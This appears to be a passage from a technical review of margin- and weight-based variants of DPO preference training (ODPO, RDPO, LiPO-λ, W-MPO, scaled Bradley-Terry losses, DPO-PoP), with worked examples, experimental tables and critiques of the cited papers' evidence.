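Reaching a margin of m takes a shift of m/β in the log-odds of the two responses. For the clear pair, that is 20 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.5, so the same margin can be modest at one β and very large at another. Lowering β increases the required shift and also weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy, and both effects move the policy further from the reference.

Viano and colleagues derive the same loss, with a margin proportional to the score gap, in a way that shows the effect on the final policy. Their Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the score r̂ to the hidden reward r in the KL-penalised objective. The best policy becomes

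π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β + r̂/β₁) / Z(x)

where a small β₁ means high trust in the scores. Solving for r and inserting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a margin of (β/β₁) · g. The preference labels now determine only r, and the scores push the policy further on top of it. If the scores happened to equal the true rewards, the result would be the ordinary solution with a weaker KL penalty of ββ₁/(β + β₁). For the shared example at β = 0.1, β₁ is 0.3 and the penalty falls to 0.075. With a margin equal to the whole score gap, it falls to 0.05.

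Very large margins also give pairs nearly equal weights whatever their grades. If the margin were four times the score gap, the starting weights in the shared example would be 0.98 for the near tie and almost exactly 1 for the clear pair. Each weight would stay near 1 until h came close to the pair's margin, which is 4 for the near tie and 24 for the clear pair. For most of that time, training would push every pair at full strength regardless of how well the model already ranks it. This is close to removing the factor 1 − ρ from DPO and may carry the same risk of a degenerate model.

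Viano and colleagues varied β₁ for a 7B model trained on UltraFeedback, keeping β at 0.1, and got the highest AlpacaEval win rate, 23.4%, with a margin equal to the score gap. A margin of a tenth of the gap gave 11.7%. Margins of 4, 10 and 12.5 times the gap gave 17.8%, 16.0% and 15.2%, the last almost the same as the model's 15.1% before preference training. The table's caption names the starting model as the opponent, but that model's own win rate was 15.1%, not the roughly 50% expected against itself, which suggests that the opponent was GPT-4, as in the main experiments.

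They also tried a penalty that keeps h − m within fixed bounds, which limits how far the model can overshoot its margins. The penalty improved results slightly for two of three base models and worsened them for the third.

### The logarithmic margin in ODPO's experiments

Amini and colleagues didn't use a margin proportional to the score gap in their main experiments. They used m = log g, with c = 1. Substituting this into the loss gives

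L = log(1 + g · e^(−h))

and a sample weight of g / (g + e^h). The starting weight is g / (1 + g), which falls to zero as the score gap disappears. For gaps below 1 the logarithm is negative, so the pair gets less weight than under DPO. Late in training, when e^h is much larger than g, the weight is nearly proportional to the score gap.

Negative margins are common in the first ODPO experiment, which trains a model to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier labels each review positive or negative. If p is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, a negative review scores 1 − p and a positive one 1 + p. Since p is at least 0.5, negative reviews score at most 0.5 and positive ones at least 1.5. Two reviews with the same label therefore differ by at most 0.5, and their starting weight is at most one third. Two reviews with opposite labels differ by at least 1 and start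 with a weight between 0.5 and 0.67. ODPO therefore reduces the weight of near ties in this experiment, and much of its advantage over DPO may come from doing so.

An ablation with 5,000 pairs supports this reading. Amini and colleagues tested the logarithm of the gap, the gap itself, and the difference between the two log-rewards, log r_w − log r_l, as margins. All three did better than DPO. Models trained with the logarithm of the gap reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while those trained with the gap itself reached that reward at a divergence of about 1. The difference of logarithms fell in between. The table shows how the three margins would weight two example pairs at the first step.

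| Margin | Two positive reviews (1.9 and 1.7) | Positive and negative review (1.9 and 0.1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Score gap | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.6 |
| Difference of logarithms | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Logarithm of the gap | 0.17 | 0.64 | 3.9 |

The function that shrinks the near tie most also moved the model least for the same reward. This is only suggestive evidence of a link, because the functions also differ in the size of their margins. The difference of logarithms also treats two negative reviews quite differently, giving a starting weight of 0.75 for scores of 0.3 and 0.1.

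### Reward and divergence on film reviews

For this task, Amini and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT2-Large on 25,000 IMDB reviews. The fine-tuned model then wrote two completions for the beginning of each review, and the classifier's scores determined the preference pairs. They trained with DPO and ODPO on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, using 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5. They sampled from each trained model with two random seeds, which gave 28 results per method.

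Each result consists of an average probability of positive sentiment (the reward) and a KL divergence from the starting model. A method can gain reward by diverging more, so comparing both numbers is fairer than comparing rewards alone. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on both measures. ODPO produced all the results on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500.

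The paper's appendix gives exact figures at β = 0.5. It includes SLiC, an older method with the same fixed margin for every pair.

| Pairs | DPO: KL | DPO: reward | ODPO: KL | ODPO: reward | SLiC: KL | SLiC: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 7,500 | 4.13 | 0.83 | 3.09 | 0.87 | 3.56 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 32.32 | 0.86 | 18.73 | 0.89 | 209.42 | 0.85 |

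ODPO has higher rewards than DPO at every dataset size, and the 90% confidence intervals for reward don't overlap. Its KL divergence is also lower at every size, but those intervals overlap. Adding the last 2,500 pairs raised reward very little for either method and increased KL divergence at least sixfold.

Amini and colleagues say the methods differ more on smaller datasets. The rewards in the table don't show this, because ODPO's lead is 0.04, 0.04 and 0.03.

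They also varied c from 0 to 1 with 7,500 pairs and β = 0.5. The highest rewards came from c = 1, and the lower-divergence results on the Pareto front came from smaller values. This fits the expectation that a stronger margin moves the model further, but it is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where DPO (ODPO with c = 0) diverged more than ODPO at the same β and dataset size. The differences between individual runs may be as large as the effect of c.

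### Toxicity and small datasets

The second experiment is the main evidence for the claim about small datasets. Amini and colleagues used the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model and 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. A toxicity classifier scored the continuations, and the margin was again the logarithm of the score gap. With 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, DPO left toxicity close to its starting level at all six values of β, while ODPO cut it by almost half. Every point on the Pareto front came from ODPO in both cases. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO, and ODPO's share of the front fell to 57%.

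The difference at 9,000 pairs is striking, but the range of dataset sizes is narrow. DPO fails with 9,000 pairs and works with 10,000, so it may simply have needed more training steps. Training DPO for longer on the smaller sets would test this, but the paper reports no such run. In both experiments, the classifier that supplied the scores also measured success, so ODPO was trained with more information than DPO about the quantity being measured.

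### Summaries with human scores

The third experiment uses human grades. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale. Amini and colleagues used 20,000 posts about relationships and paired summaries that had different ratings. They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.5 for both methods. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 100 other posts with summaries written by people.

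ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO against human summaries at all five sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is. The authors report significant differences at temperatures 0 and 0.5. Direct comparisons were less favourable to ODPO. Its win rates over DPO were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% at temperature 0.5 is clearly above chance.

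All three base models date from 2019 to 2021 and were already old when the paper appeared. In a 2026 retest with Llama 3 models and human strength ratings, Khorasani and colleagues found ODPO slightly ahead of DPO in all four comparisons, but three of the four confidence intervals include 50%.

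## LiPO-λ and weighted MPO: weights from rank and from distance to the mean

ODPO computes its margin from the two scores in a pair. When a prompt has several scored responses, a loss can also use how each response compares with the others. LiPO-λ weights each pair by how much it matters to the ranking of the whole list. The weighted form of Multi-Preference Optimization (W-MPO) weights each response by how far its score is from the mean.

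### Preference training as a ranking problem

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) trains language models with loss functions from learning to rank, the field that studies how search engines can put the best documents for a query at the top of a list. The prompt replaces the query, the responses replace the documents, and the model ranks the responses by their implicit rewards s_i. In this framing, DPO is an old pairwise ranking loss applied to lists of two responses.

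LiPO-λ starts from a standard measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Each response has a label ψ_i between 0 and 1 and a rank τ_i, which is 1 for the response with the highest implicit reward:

DCG = Σ_i G_i / D_i, with G_i = 2^ψ_i − 1 and D_i = log₂(1 + τ_i)

The gain G_i grows with the quality of the response, and the discount D_i makes lower positions count for less. The first four positions count 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. (Another base for the logarithm would only rescale everything.)

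DCG changes in jumps, when two responses swap places, so it has no useful gradient. LiPO-λ therefore uses a smooth loss in which each pair counts according to the jump that swapping it would cause. If responses i and j trade places, two terms of the sum change, and the size of the change is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|

The loss adds up DPO's loss over every pair with different labels, each multiplied by this number:

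L = −Σ Δ_ij · log σ(s_i − s_j), over all pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j

With every Δ_ij set to 1, this loss is DPO over all pairs. Small changes to the model don't change the ranks, so Δ_ij is constant in the gradient, and the sample weight is Δ_ij · (1 − ρ). As with DPO, the gradient doesn't reach zero at any finite margin. For a list of two, the discount factor is the same for every prompt, so the loss is DPO with a multiplier that grows with the score gap.

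Liu and colleagues object that losses based only on order treat a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst responses about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. It computes the gain of a response with label ψ as 2^ψ − 1. This is nearly linear between 0 and 1, so the difference in gain between two responses is close to the difference in their labels. In web search, where labels often run from 0 to 4, the same formula gives the top grade a gain of 15, so that grade dominates.

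### LiPO-λ on the near tie and the clear pair

Dividing the scores in the shared example by ten gives labels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gains of 0.87, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.23. The multipliers also depend on how the model currently ranks the responses.

| Model's ranking | Multiplier, A–B | Multiplier, A–D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (as the judge ranks them) | 0.046 | 0.36 | 7.8 |
| D, C, B, A (reversed) | 0.009 | 0.36 | 42 |
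| Average over all possible rankings | 0.038 | 0.19 | 5.1 |

At the first training step every implicit reward is zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. If the software breaks ties at random, the last row applies on average, and the clear pair gets about five times the weight of the near tie. This is close to GDPO's ratio of 4.6. Once the ranking is correct and h has reached 2 for the clear pair and 0.2 for the near tie, the sample weights are 0.043 and 0.021. The clear pair still has twice the weight of the near tie, whereas DPO gives the near tie more weight at that point. The small absolute values matter little because Liu and colleagues trained with an optimiser that rescales its steps.

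The discount also concentrates training on the top of the list. In the judge's order, the three pairs that include A have 79% of the total weight. This makes sense for a search engine, whose users mostly read the first results, but less sense for a language model, because the ranking uses implicit rewards. These measure how far each response's probability has moved from its value under the reference policy, so the response with the highest implicit reward isn't necessarily the one the model is most likely to write.

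### LiPO-λ against DPO on the same lists

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The fine-tuned model wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The same response would therefore get a lower label if the other seven were better. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses per prompt. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences was 73% for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

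All the losses used the same eight responses. The table gives win rates in per cent against the supervised fine-tuning target, with the reward model or PaLM 2-L as judge.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2-L | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each response | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
| Softmax over the list | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
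| Likelihood of the full ranking | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| DPO over all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The last two rows differ only in how the pairs are weighted, so comparing them isolates the effect of weighting. LiPO-λ leads in all four columns. PaLM 2-L's evaluations are better evidence than the reward model's scores, because the reward model also supplied the labels and was used to choose the checkpoints. In PaLM 2-L's evaluations, LiPO-λ leads clearly on dialogue, by 3.1 points, and by 1.2 points on summaries, where the 95% intervals overlap.

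The squared-error loss came last in every comparison, even though it uses the scores. It trains each implicit reward to equal its label, and since no label is negative, it never trains the model to make a response less likely than it was under the reference policy.

The softmax loss also did poorly. Liu and colleagues equate it with InfoNCA, the method of Chen and colleagues, but they divide each label by the sum of the labels instead of using exponentials. In the shared example, this would give targets of 0.35, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.12, whereas InfoNCA at its default temperature puts almost all the weight on A. The result is therefore weak evidence about InfoNCA as Chen and colleagues ran it.

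Human raters compared summaries from three of the T5-large models side by side. They preferred LiPO-λ's in 40% of cases, DPO's in 19% and the full-ranking loss's in 16%, with no clear favourite in the rest. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the summary task with an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO shrank to two percentage points (27% against 25%), and its average quality on a five-point scale was 3.90 against DPO's 3.86. With PaLM 2-L as the evaluator, LiPO-λ still led at that size by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue. T5 dates from around 2020, so results from even the larger model are weak evidence about current models.

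In further tests, DPO over all pairs improved when lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily with length. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from adding all six pairs to DPO. On both datasets in the LiPO-λ tests, replacing either the gain difference or the discount difference in the weight with a constant gave worse results, so score size and list position both seem to contribute.

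Another experiment used only human rankings, from 2,600 OpenAssistant conversations with three ranked replies each. Every prompt has the same three labels (0.83, 0.50 and 0.17), so the weights depend only on rank. The win rate was 27.1% for LiPO-λ and 25.5% for DPO. On the 155 test prompts, that is a difference of two and a half wins, counting each tie as half a win.

### MPO: one group against another

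LiPO-λ still trains the model to prefer A to B, although with a small weight. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) drops that comparison. It sorts the responses into a preferred set P, whose scores are above the prompt's mean, and a rejected set with all the others, and contrasts the two sets as wholes. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *SWEPO*, introduced the method under that title and renamed it in a 2025 revision. The unweighted loss is

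L_MPO = −log [ Σ_{i in P} exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all responses. With one preferred and one rejected response, the loss is the DPO loss. If P contains only the best response, the loss is InfoNCA with a score temperature close to zero.

The weighted form, W-MPO, adds a term to each implicit reward before the exponential:

s_i + c · |r_i − r̄|

Here r_i is the response's score, r̄ is the prompt's mean score and c is the weight coefficient, which serves as 1/α. Adding c · |r_i − r̄| inside the exponential multiplies it by w_i = exp(c · |r_i − r̄|), which is the response's weight. Gupta and colleagues give outliers the most weight because they consider very good and very bad responses the most informative.

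The gradient of the loss pushes preferred responses up and rejected responses down. Let R be the rejected set's share of the denominator. The upward push on a preferred response is R times its share of the preferred set's sum, and the downward push on a rejected response is its share of the denominator. The upward and downward pushes therefore each total R.

In the shared example, the mean is 6.5 and the distances from it are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5. With c = 1 the weights are about 12.2, 4.5, 1.6 and 33.1. The table gives the pushes at the first training step.

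| Response | Score | MPO, no weights | W-MPO, c = 0.1 | W-MPO, c = 1 | Signed distance, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.49 | +0.027 |
| B | 8 | +0.25 | +0.24 | +0.18 | +0.010 |
| C | 6 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.035 |
| D | 3 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.64 | −0.002 |

At c = 1, the worst response, D, receives the strongest push of any response and 95% of the total downward push. C, which the judge found acceptable, is therefore pushed down only slightly, but the update depends heavily on D's score. If the judge gave D a 3 by mistake, that mistake affects the update more than any other label for the prompt.

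### The cut-off at the mean

Without weights, a response just below the mean gets the same downward push as one far below it. Suppose the scores are 9, 6.6, 6.4 and 4, again with a mean of 6.5. The two middle responses are nearly tied, but MPO still applies a push of 0.25 to each, in opposite directions. Distance weighting helps most in this case, where W-MPO with c = 1 cuts both pushes to 0.04.

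Weighting by distance from the mean doesn't help when the scores form two equal groups. For scores of 10, 10, 9 and 9, the mean is 9.5 and every response is half a point away from it. All the weights are therefore equal, and each response scored 9 gets a push of −0.25. Scores of 10, 10, 1 and 1 produce the same update, so W-MPO pushes down an excellent response as hard as a terrible one if the other responses are slightly better. LiPO-λ would give the pairs in the second list about seven times as much weight as those in the first.

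The weights can also be read as margins. For a preferred response with score r_w and a rejected one with score r_l, W-MPO behaves as though it subtracted a margin of

m = c · (2r̄ − r_w − r_l)

from the gap between them. In ODPO the margin grows with the score gap. Here it depends on how far the middle of the pair lies below the prompt's mean, which is a different quantity:

| Pair | Score gap | W-MPO margin, c = 1 |
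|---|---|---|
| A–D | 6 | +1 |
| B–D | 5 | +2 |
| A–C | 3 | −2 |
| B–C | 2 | −1 |

The pair of responses with the largest gap doesn't have the largest margin. When a prompt has only two responses, the mean lies halfway between them and the margin is zero, so W-MPO reduces to plain DPO whether the responses are nearly tied or far apart. W-MPO's weights redistribute influence among the responses to one prompt. Unlike the weights in LiPO-λ and GDPO, they don't systematically reduce the influence of prompts whose responses are all about equally good.

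Unweighted MPO also treats preferred responses unequally. The upward push on each one is proportional to exp(s_i), so the response that rises first gets a larger share of the next update. If A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, A gets 73% of the upward push. W-MPO produces the same split at the start of training because their scores differ by one point. The opposite happens among rejected responses, where one that has already fallen gets a smaller downward push.

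MPO's loss approaches zero only as the probabilities of all the rejected responses vanish, so it has no stopping point. Gupta and colleagues count this as an advantage over InfoNCA, whose minimum fixes the ratios between the trained model's probabilities and the reference policy's. They would prefer to fix the model's probabilities directly. But the KL-penalised objective prescribes those ratios, so they are in effect objecting to keeping the model close to the reference policy.

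### How the weighting changed between versions

The SWEPO versions describe two kinds of weight. One is a power of the distance to the mean, |r_i − r̄|^p, where p = 0 means no weighting, and the other is exponential. In the 2025 revision, Gupta and colleagues settled on the exponential form and scaled the log-ratios by β, as DPO does.

SWEPO and the revision both use the absolute distance from the mean in some formulas and the signed difference, r_i − r̄, in others. The two agree for preferred responses but have opposite effects for rejected ones. With signed differences, D has almost no weight, and the push on C is about 20 times as strong as the push on D, as the last column of the first-step table shows. For a single pair, the signed loss is −log σ(h + c · g), where g is the score gap. This is ODPO with a negative margin, and it trains least on the pairs with the largest score gaps. The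 gradient of the signed formula makes the model reject bad responses less strongly, although Gupta and colleagues say the formula makes it reject them more strongly.

The published code uses the absolute distance but scales it down twice, first by dividing the scores by a constant and later by multiplying the distance, along with the log-ratio, by β. The recommended settings are 10 for the constant and 0.01 to 0.05 for β. At β = 0.01, each point of distance from the mean adds 0.001 to the exponent, so in the shared example every first push would be within 0.001 of 0.25. A response would have to score almost 100 points away from the mean for its weight to rise by 10%. If the training runs used this code and these settings, W-MPO was practically the same loss as MPO, and any difference between their results has another cause.

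In a test of the scaling constant with Mistral-7B, shrinking the scores too far cut W-MPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.3% to 14.4%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker contrast between responses. But weaker weighting can't explain a fall far below MPO's result, because W-MPO approaches MPO as the weights shrink, and MPO reached about 20.5% with the same base model.

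### The theorem on alignment bias

Gupta and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to use more responses. They take some measurable attribute of a response, such as its length or politeness, and define alignment bias as the difference between the attribute's average in the trained model's output and its average over all acceptable responses. With k preferred and k rejected responses per prompt, they show that

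expected bias ≤ σ_max / √k

where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of the attribute among the acceptable responses to any prompt. Going from one preferred response to two lowers this limit by 29%.

The proof uses the fact that the mean of k independent samples has a standard deviation of σ/√k, so it comes closer to the true mean as k grows. The proof requires that the attribute's variance has one finite upper limit for all prompts, that the preferred responses are independent samples from the distribution of acceptable ones, and that the model can represent that distribution.

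The proof relies mostly on a further step, which sets the trained model's average for the attribute equal to the average over the preferred training responses. The MPO loss does not ensure this equality, because it does not determine how the model divides probability among the preferred responses or how much it gives to text outside the dataset. The proof also does not use the rejected responses or the weights, so the same argument would apply to supervised fine-tuning on k good answers per prompt. Weighting outliers more heavily would, if anything, move the weighted average away from the average the theorem describes.

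UltraFeedback also violates the sampling assumption, because a response can score above its prompt's mean without being acceptable. The theorem's bound is also loose, because it ignores that independent errors on different prompts largely cancel. Over 64,000 prompts, the standard error of the average would be about σ/253 even with one preferred response per prompt. If the theorem's assumptions held, DPO's pairs would already make this kind of bias very small.

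### More responses or better weights

Gupta and colleagues report that their weighted method had the best results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-bench for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate was up to about four points higher than those of DPO and InfoNCA.

A SWEPO experiment separates the parts of that gain. SWEPO trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

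| Training | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against a random response | 9.37 | 12.59 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 8.41 | 13.36 |
| InfoNCA | 10.51 | 11.88 |
| Best response against the rest as a group | 10.73 | 15.19 |
| Preferred set against rejected set, no weights | 11.14 | 16.06 |
| The same, weights from distance | 11.70 | 16.30 |
| The same, weights from squared distance | 11.94 | 16.64 |

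The best weighted loss raises the length-controlled win rate by 4.05 points over standard DPO. Unweighted sets account for 3.47 of those points, and squared weights add the other 0.58. Gupta and colleagues report that weighting improves the length-controlled win rate by 3.6% and the raw win rate by 7.2%, but these are relative figures. The absolute gains are 0.6 and 0.8 points, and the standard error of a raw win rate near 11% on 805 prompts is about 1.1 points. On the older AlpacaEval, squared weights did slightly worse than no weights, at 87.9% against 88.8%.

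Even the larger part of the gain may not come entirely from the extra responses. The row for the best response against the rest as a group uses the same loss as InfoNCA at the low temperature that Chen and colleagues recommend, except when responses tie for first place. Yet the two rows differ by 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate, almost as much as unweighted MPO and DPO do, and by nearly nine points on the older AlpacaEval. Gupta and colleagues say that they kept the original settings for InfoNCA, and the difference presumably comes from β, the learning rate or chance. The original InfoNCA model, trained from another version of Mistral-7B, has a length-controlled win rate of 16.82%, slightly above the best SWEPO result.

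In later experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The table again gives results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Llama 3, win rate (%) | Llama 3, length-controlled (%) | Mistral, win rate (%) | Mistral, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.8 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| MPO | 50.6 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 28.2 |
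| W-MPO | 52.5 | 52.1 | 30.6 | 29.5 |

MPO's length-corrected win rate is 7.9 points higher than DPO's on Llama 3 and 1.4 points higher on Mistral, and adding the weights raises it by another 3.1 and 1.3 points. The reported standard errors are around 1.4 points for each model, so the standard error of a difference is about 2 points if the results are independent. Only the 7.9-point gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. MPO's raw win rate on Llama 3 rose by 12.8 points, much more than the corrected one, so its answers probably also became longer.

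These are the best published results for distance weighting, and they favour it for both models. Liu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that weights can help, because LiPO-λ beat an unweighted loss on the same pairs in every automatic test. LiPO-λ's weights shrink when the responses in a list are close in quality, but W-MPO's don't necessarily. Neither paper compares the two weighting schemes on the same data.

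## Human strength ratings: multiplying the loss or adding a margin

A human strength rating is a single number for each preference pair. The simplest ways to use it are to multiply the pair's DPO loss by it or to subtract it from the implicit reward gap as a margin.

### Two uses of strength in a reward model

Wang and colleagues compared both choices on HelpSteer2-Preference, with a strength m of 1, 2 or 3 for each pair. Their main comparison trains reward models, which score responses but don't write any. If a reward model gives the preferred response a score of r_w and the rejected one r_l, the three losses are:

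- regular Bradley-Terry: −log σ(r_w − r_l)
- margin Bradley-Terry: −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)
- scaled Bradley-Terry: −m · log σ(r_w − r_l)

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled form. Replacing r_w − r_l with the implicit reward gap h turns each loss into a version of DPO.

Suppose an annotator rates response A in the shared example as slightly better than B (m = 1) and much better than D (m = 3). The sample weights are then:

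| Gap h | Margin, near tie | Margin, clear pair | Ratio | Scaled, near tie | Scaled, clear pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3 |

At equal gaps, the scaled loss always gives the clear pair three times the weight of the near tie. Adding a margin gives the two pairs nearly equal weight at the start, and the clear pair's relative weight grows as training proceeds.

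Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on 6,766 pairs and measured its percentage accuracy on RewardBench. They also repeated the training starting from a model they had first trained to predict the helpfulness scores in the same dataset.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, after training on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
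| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss has the best overall accuracy from both starting points. The model trained on helpfulness scores was already 93.0% accurate before preference training, and only the scaled loss improved on that. The gains are small, though, and the paper gives one figure per loss without error margins. The order also varies by category, with the scaled loss best on Chat-Hard, where a model has to tell good answers from great ones, and the regular loss best on reasoning.

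A reward model can meet a margin without ranking responses any better, because doubling all its scores doubles every gap and leaves the order unchanged. This may be why the margin did not help overall. The scores of Wang and colleagues' best reward model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, so a margin of 3 is small by comparison. A model trained with DPO, however, can't widen h without changing what it writes.

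### The same three losses in DPO

Wang and colleagues also trained the 70B model to write text with the DPO version of each loss, and the differences nearly vanished:

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

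Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three. But the standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points, the Arena-Hard results differ by 0.3 points, and they also used MT-bench to choose checkpoints.

The settings may have made this a weak test of the margin. The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 for plain DPO and 0.001 for the other two. If this coefficient is β, the log-odds of the two responses would have to shift by 1,000 to reach a margin of 1. A more ordinary shift of 100 would raise h by only 0.1. The margin would then act as an almost constant weight of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 for the three strengths, which is close to treating all pairs alike.

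The strength ratings were more useful for training a reward model. Wang and colleagues used their best scaled reward model for online reinforcement learning, which raised the 70B model to 57.6% on AlpacaEval and 85.0% on Arena-Hard. They credit both online training and the reward information for these scores, so the scores don't measure how much the strength labels contributed.

### Inferring margins by comparing preferences

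Annotators who agree on the better response may still use a rating scale differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* therefore replaces the scale with a yes-or-no judgement. An annotator looks at two preferences, possibly for different prompts, and picks the stronger one. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the gap between C and D is a lower limit for the gap between A and B. The method, DPO-PoP, uses that lower limit as a margin:

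L = −log σ(h_strong − m), where m is h_weak limited to the range from 0 to 10

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies h_weak, which is held constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The limits on m stop the margins from growing together indefinitely.

Because only the stronger preference in each comparison updates the model, the choice of which preferences to compare also acts as a sample weight. The researchers used two methods to build a set of comparisons twice as large as the set of preferences. Random sampling draws both preferences at random, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one about 3.6 times per epoch, while one stronger than only 10% is the stronger one about 0.4 times. DPO-PoP with random sampling therefore combines a margin with a multiplier. Iterative sampling matches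 each preference with two weaker ones, so weak and strong preferences get equal weight.

The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. The grades here are score gaps from AI judges, not human ratings. One version of DPO used the gaps as margins and another as multipliers. DPO-PoP used them only to decide which preference was stronger. The table gives averages over six training runs. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The win rates over plain DPO come from UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

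| Loss | Accuracy (%) | RewardBench (%) | Win rate over DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.15 | 75.46 | – | 11.74 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.18 | 75.78 | 54.9 | 11.74 |
| Score gap as margin | 71.85 | 77.45 | 61.3 | 12.40 |
| Score gap as multiplier | 72.05 | 77.13 | 53.7 | 10.99 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 79.97 | 76.73 | 57.8 | 12.30 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.09 | 78.87 | 62.4 | 14.24 |

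### Better accuracy did not bring better text

Iterative sampling raised test accuracy by about eight points over every other loss. The gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong preferences fell. Random sampling ranked strong preferences more accurately. Its overall accuracy was no higher than DPO's, but both judges rated its model's text as better.

The margin and multiplier versions show the same mismatch between accuracy and win rate. Their accuracies are within 0.2 points of each other, but the margin's win rate over DPO is 7.6 points higher. Even the fixed margin, which ignores the grades, has a slightly higher win rate than the multiplier. The order is the same for Llama 3.1 8B, with win rates of 59% for the margin, 55% for the fixed margin and 52% for the multiplier. In a further experiment with only 5,000 preferences, the multiplier had the highest accuracy of all the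 losses (64.0%) and the lowest win rate (50.7%). Furuta and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with soft labels, where the model with the highest classification accuracy wrote the worst plans.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* explains the mismatch with a bound on the error of a linear reward function. The bound includes the term √(Σ 1/m_i²), where m_i is the margin of training pair i. Pairs with small margins dominate this sum, and iterative sampling includes more of them. But the theorem covers only test data from the same distribution as the training data, where iterative sampling did best, so it doesn't explain the method's weaker text. The paper also cites the difference between the training data and the model's own writing, which is outside the theorem's scope. A simpler explanation is that weak preferences contain more labelling errors and quirks of the judge,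 which a model can learn without writing better answers.

The margin's advantage over the multiplier also depended on how long training lasted. After a second epoch, the margin's win rate fell from 61.3% to 56.1%, while the multiplier's rose from 53.7% to 59.5%. A positive margin gives every pair more weight than DPO does, so the model may change faster and overtrain sooner. RewardBench accuracy fell for both losses in the second epoch.

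### How much the comparisons contribute to DPO-PoP

DPO-PoP also worked with realistic labels. When GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two preferences was stronger, random sampling had a 62.2% win rate over DPO, compared with 56.9% for score gaps used as margins. The difference was smaller on AlpacaEval (11.1% versus 10.4%), and the error margins overlapped.

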